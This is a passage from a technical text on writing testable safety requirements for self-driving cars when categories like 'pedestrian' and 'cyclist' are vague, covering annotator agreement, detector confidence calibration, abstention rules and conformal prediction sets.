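Shares do not combine by any fixed rule for "or". Suppose the 50 annotators answer "is she a pedestrian?" and "is she a cyclist?" separately, with 20 and 30 saying yes. The share for "pedestrian or cyclist" depends on how the two groups overlap:

| Only pedestrian | Only cyclist | Both | Neither | Pedestrian or cyclist | Pedestrian and cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
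| 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rows match the values that the Łukasiewicz, product and Gödel connectives give for degrees of 0.4 and 0.6, so each set of connectives is correct for one pattern of answers. In general, the share for "A or B" lies between the larger of the two shares and their sum, capped at 1, and finding its exact value requires the joint answers.

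In their 2025 KITTI data, Penquitt and colleagues compute the share for "pedestrian" by multiplying the share for "real human" by the share for "walking, running or standing". This is correct only if the answers are independent. If 8 of 11 people say "human" and 8 of 11 say "standing", the product is 0.53, but the share who accept both could be anything from 0.45 to 0.73. If the dataset counts an object as a pedestrian at 0.5 or above, multiplying the shares could change whether this object is included.

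A form that allows only one label avoids the problem by making overlap impossible, so the shares for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" add up. But the form itself imposes the rule that nobody is both, and annotators who think someone is neither can say so only if the form has that option.

### Annotators as sharpenings

An annotator who consistently labels all 1,001 people in the row draws a sharp boundary between pedestrians and cyclists, and so supplies one sharpening. An annotator who calls person 600 a pedestrian but person 590 a cyclist does not supply a sharpening, because person 590 has more of her weight on the ground than person 600 does.

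If a label counts as supertrue only when all the annotators agree on it, the car must brake for anything that even one of them calls a pedestrian. This is too strict if annotators make mistakes. With 50 annotators and a 2% error rate, 64% of lamp posts would get at least one pedestrian vote, and the car would have to brake for them.

A quota allows for mistakes, but somebody has to choose it, and the choice can change the result considerably. Penquitt and colleagues searched the KITTI data for pedestrians the original annotators had missed, excluding very small figures and the areas KITTI does not score. They found 228 with a quota of 0.5 and 97 with a quota of 0.8, using the same images and answers.

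A quota also makes the verdict depend partly on which annotators are chosen. Suppose 40% of all speakers would call an object a pedestrian. A randomly chosen panel of 11 has about a 25% chance of producing a majority for "pedestrian", so two laboratories that follow the same procedure may disagree. A quota below 100% can also accept two statements while rejecting their conjunction, as can a rule based on a majority of sharpenings.

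A checker can avoid some of these difficulties by evaluating the whole requirement under each annotator's labels and counting the verdicts only at the end. For example, a car that neither gives way to the half-mounted cyclist nor leaves her 1.5 m of room breaks a rule under all 50 sets of labels, so the developer needs no quota for that verdict. This method requires a record of who gave which answer, which crowdsourced datasets often lack. Klugmann and colleagues note that individual annotators can rarely be identified in their setting. In CIFAR-10H, each participant saw only 200 of the 10,000 images, so each person's boundary is known for at most a small part of the collection.

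### Unanimity under a labelling rule

Annotators can agree completely about a borderline case if their instructions tell them what to write. Schwirten and colleagues report a widely used rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. Under this rule, all 50 annotators should label the half-mounted cyclist a pedestrian, so her degree as a pedestrian would be 1. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset recorded from bicycles and e-scooters, counts a person travelling with a bicycle as a cyclist even while stationary or mounting it, and as a pedestrian only when pushing it. Annotators who follow that rule would presumably all call her a cyclist, so her degree as a pedestrian would be 0. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people, puts upright pedestrians and cyclists among the same targets, so its annotators need not choose. The objection is that such shares measure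 how well annotators follow a rule and don't show whether the word is vague.

Defenders of the shares can reply that a checker may want this. If the safety requirement adopts the one-foot rule as its definition of "pedestrian", unanimous labels show that people can apply the definition consistently. The requirement then concerns a technical term, and its writer still has to defend where that definition draws the line. A car could pass every test against the labels and still class such a woman differently from Lord Justice Waller, whose remark in *Crank v Brooks* put her on the other side of the line.

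The reply does not show that the share measures membership in the ordinary word's extension. To measure that, a developer could ask some annotators to label without a rule, or compare several datasets' rules and treat each as a sharpening. Either method would reveal the disagreement that a single rule suppresses, though a rule rarely suppresses all of it. Schwirten and colleagues show pictures in which nobody can tell whether a rider's foot touches the ground, and they argue that no finite set of instructions covers every case. They add that longer instructions cause further mistakes because annotators cannot remember them all.

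## What an object detector's confidence score measures

An object detector learns from annotators' labels and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to every object it reports. For the half-mounted cyclist, it might return a box labelled "cyclist, 0.6", which is also the share of our 50 annotators who called her a cyclist. Whether a fuzzy requirement should use such scores directly depends on whether they are probabilities, membership degrees or only a way of ranking detections.

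### How a detector produces a score

A typical detector proposes many candidate boxes, computes a raw number for each class in each box, and uses a formula to convert these numbers into scores. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) compares detectors that use different formulas. Faster R-CNN uses a softmax, which makes the scores for all the classes and "background" add up to 1. ATSS and Deformable DETR use a separate sigmoid for each class, so the scores for one box can add up to more or less than 1.

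The formula affects how scores combine in compound phrases. Suppose a box gets 0.45 for "pedestrian" and 0.45 for "cyclist". If these are probabilities from a softmax, the probability of "pedestrian or cyclist" is 0.9. If they come from sigmoids, that probability could be anything from 0.45 to 0.9.

Many detectors multiply the class score by a second number. In several versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, this number is an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. In other detectors, it is a prediction of how well the box overlaps the object. A box with a class score of 0.9 and a predicted overlap of 0.7 gets 0.63, and so does a box with a class score of 0.7 and a predicted overlap of 0.9. A reader cannot tell from the final score which of the two was lower.

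The software then drops boxes that it classifies as background and removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Suppression usually runs separately for each class, so the half-mounted cyclist may keep both a "cyclist" box at 0.6 and a "pedestrian" box at 0.4. If it runs across classes, the pedestrian box is deleted and a checker never receives the 0.4. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that these steps also change how far one can trust the scores, as the class scores of Faster R-CNN were too low before post-processing and too high after it.

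### Which event the score could be the probability of

To interpret a detector's confidence score as a probability, we have to specify the event it refers to. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) use the event that a detection has the right class and its box overlaps an annotated box by at least a stated amount. A score of 0.9 is then accurate if 90 of every 100 detections with that score match an annotation in both respects.

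This event depends on what annotators did as well as what was in the road. Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026), in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, point out that annotation sources can disagree about whether an object is present, where its box belongs and what class it is. For the half-mounted cyclist, a disagreement about class can also lead to different boxes. Suppose annotators draw a pedestrian's box around the person alone, 60 by 170 pixels, and a cyclist's box around the person and the bicycle, 170 by 180 pixels. If the smaller box lies inside the larger, their overlap is 10,200 ÷ 30,600 = 0.33. A detector that gave her the annotators' label but drew the other box would fail a test that requires an overlap of 0.5.

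Other studies define a match differently. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) follows the driving dataset nuScenes, which matches boxes by the distance between their centres. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that overlap is unsuitable for the tiny figures of people in infrared drone images. A score that accurately gives the probability of a match under one rule can therefore be inaccurate under another.

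### Calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if, for every p, a share p of its predictions with score p are correct. One can measure departures from this by sorting predictions into bins by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

sum over all bins of: (predictions in the bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct − average score|

For example, suppose 100 predictions have an average score of 0.9 and 80 are correct, while another 100 have an average score of 0.6 and 55 are correct. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.05, so the ECE is their average, 0.075.

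*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this measure to show that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but often much too confident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer one. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant chosen on images held back from training, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%. It doesn't change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

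Küppers and colleagues adapt expected calibration error to detectors by replacing the share of correct predictions with precision, and call the result detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). The same Faster R-CNN detector, tested on the COCO dataset of everyday photographs, had a D-ECE of 19.2% when a match required an overlap of 0.6 and 32.5% when it required 0.75. Replacing each score with the precision measured in its bin reduced either error to about 0.9%, but each overlap requirement needed its own replacements.

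A detector can have a low calibration error overall and still give inaccurate scores for particular kinds of object. Suppose that half the detections scored at 0.6 show clear cases and match the annotations 90% of the time, while the other half show borderline cases and match 30% of the time. Together they match 60% of the time, so the score appears calibrated although it is wrong for both groups. Similarly, Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error was larger near the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road often first appears.

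Calibration on one dataset may also fail on another. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) recalibrated Deformable DETR with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from old scores to new ones. Fitting the function to COCO images reduced the D-ECE on other COCO images from 12.8% to 1.3%, but fitting it to images from another dataset, Objects365, raised the D-ECE to 14.2%.

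None of these measures gives the probability that an area is free of people, which a car needs before driving through it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested detector scores for this purpose and found an expected calibration error of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Temperature scaling, which stretches the raw numbers, reduced the error to 0.54, and Platt scaling, which also shifts them, reduced it to 0.002. But for areas of a different size from those used in the fitting, the error returned to about its original level. Detectors do not output a probability that an area is empty, so there is no such prediction to recalibrate.

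### Including the quality of the box

Two detectors can have the same precision although one draws much tighter boxes. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define a localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE), under which a score should equal precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct detections. Kuzucu and colleagues go further and remove the minimum overlap for a match, so that the score should equal the expected overlap itself. They call the resulting error LaECE₀. In one of their pictures, the detector's boxes overlap two annotated cars by 0.74 and 0.48. The ideal scores differ between the three measures:

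| Measure | Car with overlap 0.74 | Car with overlap 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE, match at 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE, match at 0.5 | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE₀ | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Under LaECE₀, a confidence score represents an expected overlap, which is an average size. A car that is certainly there can score 0.48 because its box is badly placed, so the score is neither the probability that a car is present nor the degree to which the object is a car.

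Improving a detector on one measure can make it worse on another. Kuzucu and colleagues obtained these results for Deformable DETR on COCO:

| Recalibration | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2% | 8.9% |

A specification that demands "calibrated scores" without naming the event allows a developer to pick whichever measure gives the better result.

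Calibration is also separate from accuracy. On street scenes with added fog, Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce calibration error (LaECE₀) from 18.5% to 10.0%. But a combined measure of error from missed objects, false alarms and imprecise boxes stayed at about 69%, compared with 57% in clear weather.

### The score as a share of annotators

There is a mathematical reason to expect some scores to approximate membership degrees. Suppose the training data contain many pictures that a network cannot tell apart from the picture of the half-mounted cyclist. One randomly chosen annotator labels each picture, and a share q of them choose "cyclist". The network has to give all these pictures the same score s. Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, is −ln s for a picture labelled "cyclist" and −ln(1 − s) for any other, so the average penalty is

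L(s) = −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

Its slope is

L′(s) = −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s)

The slope is zero when q(1 − s) = (1 − q)s, or s = q. It is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above q, so the penalty has a single minimum at s = q. If 60% of annotators choose "cyclist", the average penalty is 0.67 at a score of 0.6 and 0.98 at a score of 0.9. The network therefore minimizes the average penalty by outputting the share of annotators who choose "cyclist", even though each label it received was either "cyclist" or "not a cyclist". The same holds for any number of classes. In a detector, the relevant share is the proportion of annotators who would draw a matching box and give it that label.

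A real network that memorises its training pictures can miss this minimum, because it can lower the penalty by moving each score towards whichever label the picture happens to have. Guo and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-100, where the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% during one stretch of training while the cross-entropy on those pictures got worse. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) offer a way to check for such problems in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. They prove that a model is close to calibrated if, and only if, no adjustment of its scores by a function of limited steepness would reduce the penalty much.

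Training on majority votes also changes the optimal score. If 60% of speakers call her a cyclist, a network trained on the majority votes of 11-person panels should output about 0.75, the chance that such a panel votes for "cyclist". *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that recalibration on majority votes can look successful in the usual tests while the scores remain far from the annotators' distribution. Using one annotator's answer per example worked as well as using the full distribution, as the derivation suggests.

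Developers can also move the optimum deliberately. If they triple the penalty for missing a pedestrian, the best score for a person whom a share q of annotators call a pedestrian becomes 3q ÷ (3q + 1 − q), so a share of 40% gives 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67. This may be a sensible safety measure, but the score no longer equals the share of speakers who would use the word.

### Clear and blurred views

Even at the optimum, a score is a membership degree only if the picture shows everything relevant. Suppose annotators can consult later, clearer frames that the detector does not receive. The best score for a blurred picture is then an average over the scenes it might show:

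score = sum over possible scenes of: probability of the scene given the picture × share of annotators who would say "cyclist"

Annotators call everyone who is clearly riding a cyclist and nobody who is clearly walking. Three different pictures can then have the same best score:

| Picture | What it could show | Best score for "cyclist" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | half-mounted, for certain | 0.6 |
| Blurred | riding (0.6) or walking (0.4) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
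| Blurred | riding (0.3), half-mounted (0.5) or walking (0.2) | 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6 |

Only the score for the clear picture measures vagueness alone. If the annotators see only the blurred picture, the score reflects how they guess.

Training a separate detector for each annotator might help to tell these pictures apart. If every annotator applies "cyclist" consistently, some detectors should score the clear picture near 0 and others near 1. All of them should give about 0.6 to the picture in which the person could be either riding or walking.

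Campi, Tondo and colleagues built detectors of this kind in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026), though they tested them for calibration and not for this purpose. Two experts marked the healthy organoids, small clusters of tissue grown from tumours, in 80 microscope images. One marked about 60 per image and the other about 40, and their agreement was only 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained ten detectors on each expert's labels and averaged the scores of all 20, counting a missing detection as 0. The D-ECE was 0.08, against 0.15 for 20 detectors trained on a mixture of both experts' labels, and accuracy was about the same. The result is encouraging, but it comes from two experts and a test set of 20 images. The experts also agreed on the test labels together, so the experiment does not show that the averaged scores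 match the share of experts who would accept an object.

### Scores that only rank

Many scores may be neither probabilities nor membership degrees. Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, which they compute by lowering the score threshold step by step and recording precision and recall. The result depends only on the order of the detections. Squaring every score would not change it, so a detector can do very well with scores on an arbitrary scale. Rank & Sort R-CNN, one of the detectors that Oksuz and colleagues tested, uses a training penalty based on ranking.

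The scale can be arbitrary in detectors that accept a written description of what to look for. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of such detectors in agriculture, reports that the same object may score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another.

Rescaling confidence scores can change the results of fuzzy connectives. Suppose a detector scores two people for "dark-clothed" and "cyclist". Ann gets 0.6 and 0.5, and Beth gets 0.8 and 0.4. The table shows each person's degree of "dark-clothed and cyclist" with the original scores, with every score squared, and with the temperature halved, which replaces each score s with s² ÷ (s² + (1 − s)²).

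| Rule for "and" | Original: Ann, Beth | Squared: Ann, Beth | Temperature halved: Ann, Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.25, 0.16 | 0.5, 0.31 |
| Product | 0.3, 0.32 | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.29 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.19, 0.25 |

The minimum always ranks Ann first. Łukasiewicz's rule ranks Beth first on the original scores, but squaring them produces a tie at 0. The product also ranks Beth first, but halving the temperature puts Ann first. If the scores are only rankings, none of these scales is more correct than the others, so a verdict that depends on the product or on Łukasiewicz's rule has no clear meaning.

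Applying the same increasing function to every score preserves the order of the minimums, but developers often recalibrate each class separately, which can change that order. If they square only the scores for "dark-clothed", Ann's minimum becomes 0.36 and Beth's 0.4, which reverses their order. With negation, even applying the same function to every score can reverse a comparison. On the original scores, Ann is dark-clothed to degree 0.6 and not a cyclist to degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Squaring both scores changes these degrees to 0.36 and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

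### What "score above 0.5" commits the writer to

Suppose a specification requires the car to brake for any object whose pedestrian score is above 0.5. Like other thresholds on measurable quantities, this one does well on evidence and agreement, but it makes the meaning of "pedestrian" depend on one version of one detector. If a retrained version outputs the square of each old score, its average precision will be the same, but the car will brake only for objects that used to score above 0.71.

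The same score also means different things for different detectors. Oksuz and colleagues looked for the threshold that best balanced missed objects, false alarms and loose boxes on COCO. It was about 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, and at those thresholds each detector reported about six objects per image. A threshold of 0.5 would be too strict for ATSS and too lenient for Faster R-CNN.

Whether the writer can justify the threshold depends on what the score measures. If it is the probability that somebody is in the car's path, the writer can set the threshold by comparing how bad the two possible errors are. For example, if hitting a person is 99 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability is above 0.01. This argument doesn't apply when the detector has a clear view of the half-mounted cyclist and gives "cyclist" a score of 0.6. She is certainly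 in the road, so the score doesn't mean there is a 40% chance that braking for her is unnecessary.

To keep the requirement's meaning after retraining, the writer has to fix:

1. the class and the labelling instructions, including whether each label is one person's answer or a majority vote
2. the rule for matching a detection to an annotation
3. the steps that turn raw outputs into final scores, including suppression and recalibration
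4. the images and conditions on which somebody checks the scores
5. the largest error allowed in that check.

It is often better to fix the permitted error and let the threshold vary. A requirement might allow the detector to miss at most 2% of the people labelled "pedestrian or cyclist" in a reference set. If the detector misses the half-mounted cyclist, she counts towards the 2% whichever of the two labels the annotators gave her. If the scores were squared, a developer would repeat the check and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, and the detector would find the same people as before.

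*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes a method for choosing the threshold that gives a statistical guarantee on a selected error. Calibration alone does not provide this guarantee (*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, 2026). A threshold tuned in clear weather also gives no guarantee about misses in fog (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, 2026), so the reference set has to include the conditions in which the car will drive.

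## Abstention as a third verdict

A detector that has to label the half-mounted cyclist will choose the class with the higher score, however close the two scores are. Engineers can also let a classifier give no label, which is called abstention or rejection, and a specification can treat this as a third verdict alongside "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rule and relates its error rate to its rejection rate.

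Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a refusal costs c and a correct label costs nothing. If the most probable class has probability p, then

expected cost of answering = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

expected cost of abstaining = c

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of c. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and naming a less probable class has a higher expected loss. The classifier should therefore abstain when c is less than 1 − p, which is the same as p being below 1 − c.

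If we read the half-mounted cyclist's degrees, 0.6 and 0.4, as probabilities, and do the same for everyone in the row of 1,001, then person n is a cyclist with probability n/1,000.

| Cost of abstaining | Lowest p for an answer | Half-mounted cyclist | People refused a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | abstain | 301 to 699 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | "cyclist" | 451 to 549 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | "cyclist" | nobody |

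She is the same in every row of the table. The value of c might reflect how much a needless slowdown annoys passengers, and a company that minds slowdowns more will build a classifier that calls her a cyclist. At c = 0.3, the classifier refuses to classify almost the same people we called borderline, 300 to 700, but only because of the numbers we chose. Chow's rule gives the engineer a good reason to refuse at one point and not another, but that reason concerns consequences and would be the same if the word "pedestrian" were crisp.

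The half-mounted cyclist has no correct label, so 0.6 must be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would say "cyclist". An "error" then means disagreeing with that annotator.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. When they are not, a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off between errors and refusals, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000).

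### Coverage and selective risk

Costs are hard to state for a car. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, invite the reader to imagine setting them for an autopilot that disengages itself. They fix an error rate instead, and use two measures:

coverage = share of inputs that the classifier answers

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ answers

If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 pictures and gets 16 of the 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. The 200 refusals do not count as errors. A developer can set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the first the bounded-improvement model and the second the bounded-abstention model.

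Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure finds a threshold for a classifier that somebody has already trained:

1. Run the classifier on m labelled images that it did not see in training, and sort them by confidence score.
2. Try the score in the middle of the list as a threshold. Count the answers above it, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute an upper limit b on the true error rate. This is the rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ ÷ s, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and s is the number of thresholds to be tried.
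4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, so that the classifier answers more. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

With 5,000 images, s is 13. If the classifier makes no errors, the equation in the third step becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ ÷ 13. For a target of 2% and a δ of 0.001, n must be at least ln(0.001 ÷ 13) ÷ ln(0.98), which rounds up to 469, so the procedure can't certify even this classifier until it has answered 469 test images.

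The original results are dated, because later networks are more accurate. A network with an error rate of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10 answered 79% of the test images when the target error rate was 1%, and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a target of 2%, a network answered 59% of the images when allowed five guesses per image and 26% when allowed one.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled images and the future ones come independently from the same distribution. It also limits only the average error rate over all answers. If half-mounted cyclists are rare enough, a classifier could mislabel every one of them with high confidence and still meet the 2% target.

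### Refusals that come too late

Ideally, a classifier would abstain on exactly the pictures it would get wrong. One that classifies 90% of pictures correctly would then answer those 90% and make no errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) analyses why real classifiers fall short of this ideal. One cause is that their confidence scores rank some wrong answers above right ones. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function cannot fix this, because it preserves the ranking. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall, because averaging changes the ranking.

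Borderline cases contribute to a different cause of the shortfall, which Rabanser and Papernot call Bayes noise. If annotators split 60 to 40 over a picture, even the best possible classifier will disagree with 40% of them, so a better model cannot remove this part of the shortfall.

The shortfall grows when conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially damaged pictures and on tissue images from a hospital that had not supplied the training data. As the pictures became less like the training data, the classifiers made more confident mistakes, and abstention, in their words, "no longer isolates easy inputs". *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains more generally that a guarantee that holds under any change must either assume something about the change or allow the system not to commit itself everywhere.

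When a box scores below an object detector's threshold, the software deletes it, and the car receives the same output as it would for an empty road. Raising the threshold therefore causes more deletions, not abstentions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measures how such thresholds perform when the detector may miss at most 20% of objects. A single threshold for all weathers missed 25% in fog, and one chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for the night-time conditions brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for them all. A detector that abstained properly would keep the box and withhold only the class, so its output would still show that something was there.

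### Competing classes and unfamiliar inputs

In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) divide a classifier's refusals to predict by cause. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier refuses because it cannot reliably tell the classes apart near the input. The classes may overlap there, or the model may be too simple to separate them. In novelty rejection, it refuses because the input is too unlike the training data. A novelty rejector can work as a separate filter in front of the classifier, because it only has to compare the input with the training set.

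| Picture | Do two classes compete? | Is it unfamiliar? | Is she a borderline pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-mounted cyclist, many similar training pictures | yes | no | yes |
| Half-mounted cyclist, no similar training pictures | perhaps | yes | yes |
| Woman hidden below the shoulders by a van | yes | no | unknown |
| Woman walking in a carnival costume | perhaps not | yes | no |

Only ambiguity rejection can track borderline cases. If developers add 10,000 pictures of half-mounted cyclists to the training data, a novelty rejector will accept the next one as familiar. Annotators will still disagree about how to label her, so the scores for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" will still be close, and an ambiguity rejector will still refuse to choose. But it will also refuse to classify a woman partly hidden behind a van, so its refusal does not prove that a case is borderline.

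Experiments support the distinction only weakly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared various uncertainty scores with disagreement among annotators of ImageNet photographs. For almost all the methods, the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order. The exception was the Mahalanobis method, whose scores were uncorrelated with disagreement. This method measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal features. It was the best at detecting damaged pictures, but it was the only method trained on that kind of damage, and its advantage vanished when the damage was a little worse.

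Some methods produce two scores, one meant for each kind of uncertainty, but the two had correlations of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. An engineer who wants separate reasons for refusing therefore can't rely on such a pair. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining two unrelated scores instead, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and an ordinary network's uncertainty.

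### Sets of labels

A classifier that can't choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" may still be able to rule out "litter bin". Conformal prediction uses this by returning a set of labels. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, describe a common version:

1. Take n labelled pictures that the classifier did not see in training, and record the score it gives to the correct label of each.
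2. Choose a permitted miss rate α. Let k be α(n + 1), rounded down, and let τ be the kth smallest of the recorded scores.
3. For a new picture, return every label with a score of at least τ.

The probability that the set contains the correct label is then at least 1 − α. If the new picture comes from the same source as the n old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order, leaving ties aside. The set misses that label only if the score is among the k lowest, which has probability k ÷ (n + 1). With 999 old pictures and an α of 5%, k is 50 and the probability of a miss is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%.

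This is called the coverage guarantee, although "coverage" here does not refer to how often a classifier answers. The guarantee holds even if the scores are not accurate probabilities, but poor scores make the sets larger.

Suppose τ is 0.35. The half-mounted cyclist's scores of 0.6 and 0.4 are both high enough, so the output is {pedestrian, cyclist}. If τ were 0.5, the output would be {cyclist}, so conformal prediction has a sharp threshold too. The difference lies in what a car can do with the output:

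| Output | What the car can conclude about "brake for any pedestrian or cyclist" |
|---|---|
| {cyclist} | it must brake |
| {pedestrian, cyclist} | it must brake |
| {pedestrian, litter bin} | it must brake on one label but not on the other |
| {litter bin, traffic cone} | it need not brake |
| refusal | nothing |

When the output is {pedestrian, cyclist}, the requirement applies whichever label is right, just as "pedestrian or cyclist" can be supertrue when neither part is. If the output is only a refusal, the object might be a person or a plastic bag, so a cautious car would have to brake for both and would brake much more often than one that received sets. However, the set does not show why it contains both labels, since the woman behind the van can get the same output as the half-mounted cyclist.

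*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes another method for driver displays, which replaces a large set with a broader class that covers it. A set such as {pedestrian, cyclist} might become "person". This is easier to read, but it omits that the object could be a cyclist, which matters if the car must leave cyclists 1.5 m of room.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* applies conformal prediction to detectors in two steps. It first chooses the score threshold that decides which boxes to keep, then enlarges the boxes and builds a set of labels for each. On COCO, with a permitted class miss rate of 5%, the sets missed 5.1% of labels. They contained an average of 1.04 or 1.07 labels, depending on the construction method, so nearly all objects received a single label.

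These figures are averages over images. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the same miss rate for each image. Developers can require a separate guarantee for each class, but half-mounted cyclists usually don't have their own class.

### Three requirements for a classifier that may refuse

Abstention allows engineers to write requirements that they can test without deciding what a borderline object is. For example:

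- Errors: of the objects that the classifier labels, it labels at most 1% wrongly.
- Coverage: it labels at least 95% of all objects within 20 m, and at least 90% of wheelchair users.
- Safe action: whenever it refuses to label an object within 20 m ahead, the car brakes within 0.5 s.

A classifier that abstained on every input would never make an error, so a limit on errors means little without a minimum coverage. The minimum matters more here than for benchmark ignore regions, because the system under test chooses which objects to exclude, rather than the organisers choosing them beforehand. A separate minimum for wheelchair users prevents the system from meeting the overall minimum while abstaining on all of them.

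A monitor can check during a drive that the required safe action follows a refusal, because a refusal is a recorded output and the atom "the classifier has refused" is crisp. Without this requirement, software might treat a refusal as harmless, much as Uber's software treated the label "other" in Tempe.

Researchers often propose handing refused cases to somebody or something else. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists a human expert, a more powerful model and further data collection as options. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagined a car alerting its driver, but a driver who has to look up and understand the scene can't be relied on to brake within half a second, so the car needs an automatic response. In driver monitoring, *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) argues that missing a dangerous state can be worse than abstaining and triggering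 a safety intervention.

The response also has to suit how often the classifier refuses. If one object is in view, the camera takes 25 frames a second and coverage is 95%, the classifier refuses 1.25 times a second on average. A car that braked hard each time would be undrivable and might be hit from behind. The specification writer could require higher coverage, require several refusals in a row before the car brakes, or have the car slow gently at first. Each choice has to leave the car enough distance to stop.

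### Difficult pictures and borderline cases

One objection is that abstention does not address vagueness. Developers count errors against crisp labels, so the classifier learns to abstain where it would fail to reproduce those labels, whether or not the case is borderline. It may abstain on a blurred picture of someone who is clearly walking. If the annotators counted anyone with a foot on the ground as a pedestrian, it may label the half-mounted cyclist with confidence because it has learned that rule.

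Stutz and colleagues show that crisp labels also weaken the conformal guarantee. Most datasets keep only the label that won a vote among annotators, so the guarantee applies only to that label. In their study of skin conditions, experts often disagreed, and more opinions would probably not have resolved the disagreement. Prediction sets calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when the researchers compared them with the experts' own annotations.

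One remedy is to draw a label at random from each picture's label distribution and calibrate on the drawn labels. Suppose there are 99 calibration pictures. Of these, 79 show clear cases, whose correct labels score 0.95. The other 20 show half-mounted cyclists, with scores of 0.6 for "cyclist" and 0.4 for "pedestrian". With α at 5%, τ is the fifth smallest of the drawn labels' scores.

| Labels used for calibration | Five smallest scores | τ | Set for a half-mounted cyclist | Share of annotators' labels covered |
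|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | all 0.6 | 0.6 | {cyclist} | 92% |
| Drawn from the distribution, 12 "cyclist" and 8 "pedestrian" | all 0.4 | 0.4 | {pedestrian, cyclist} | 100% |

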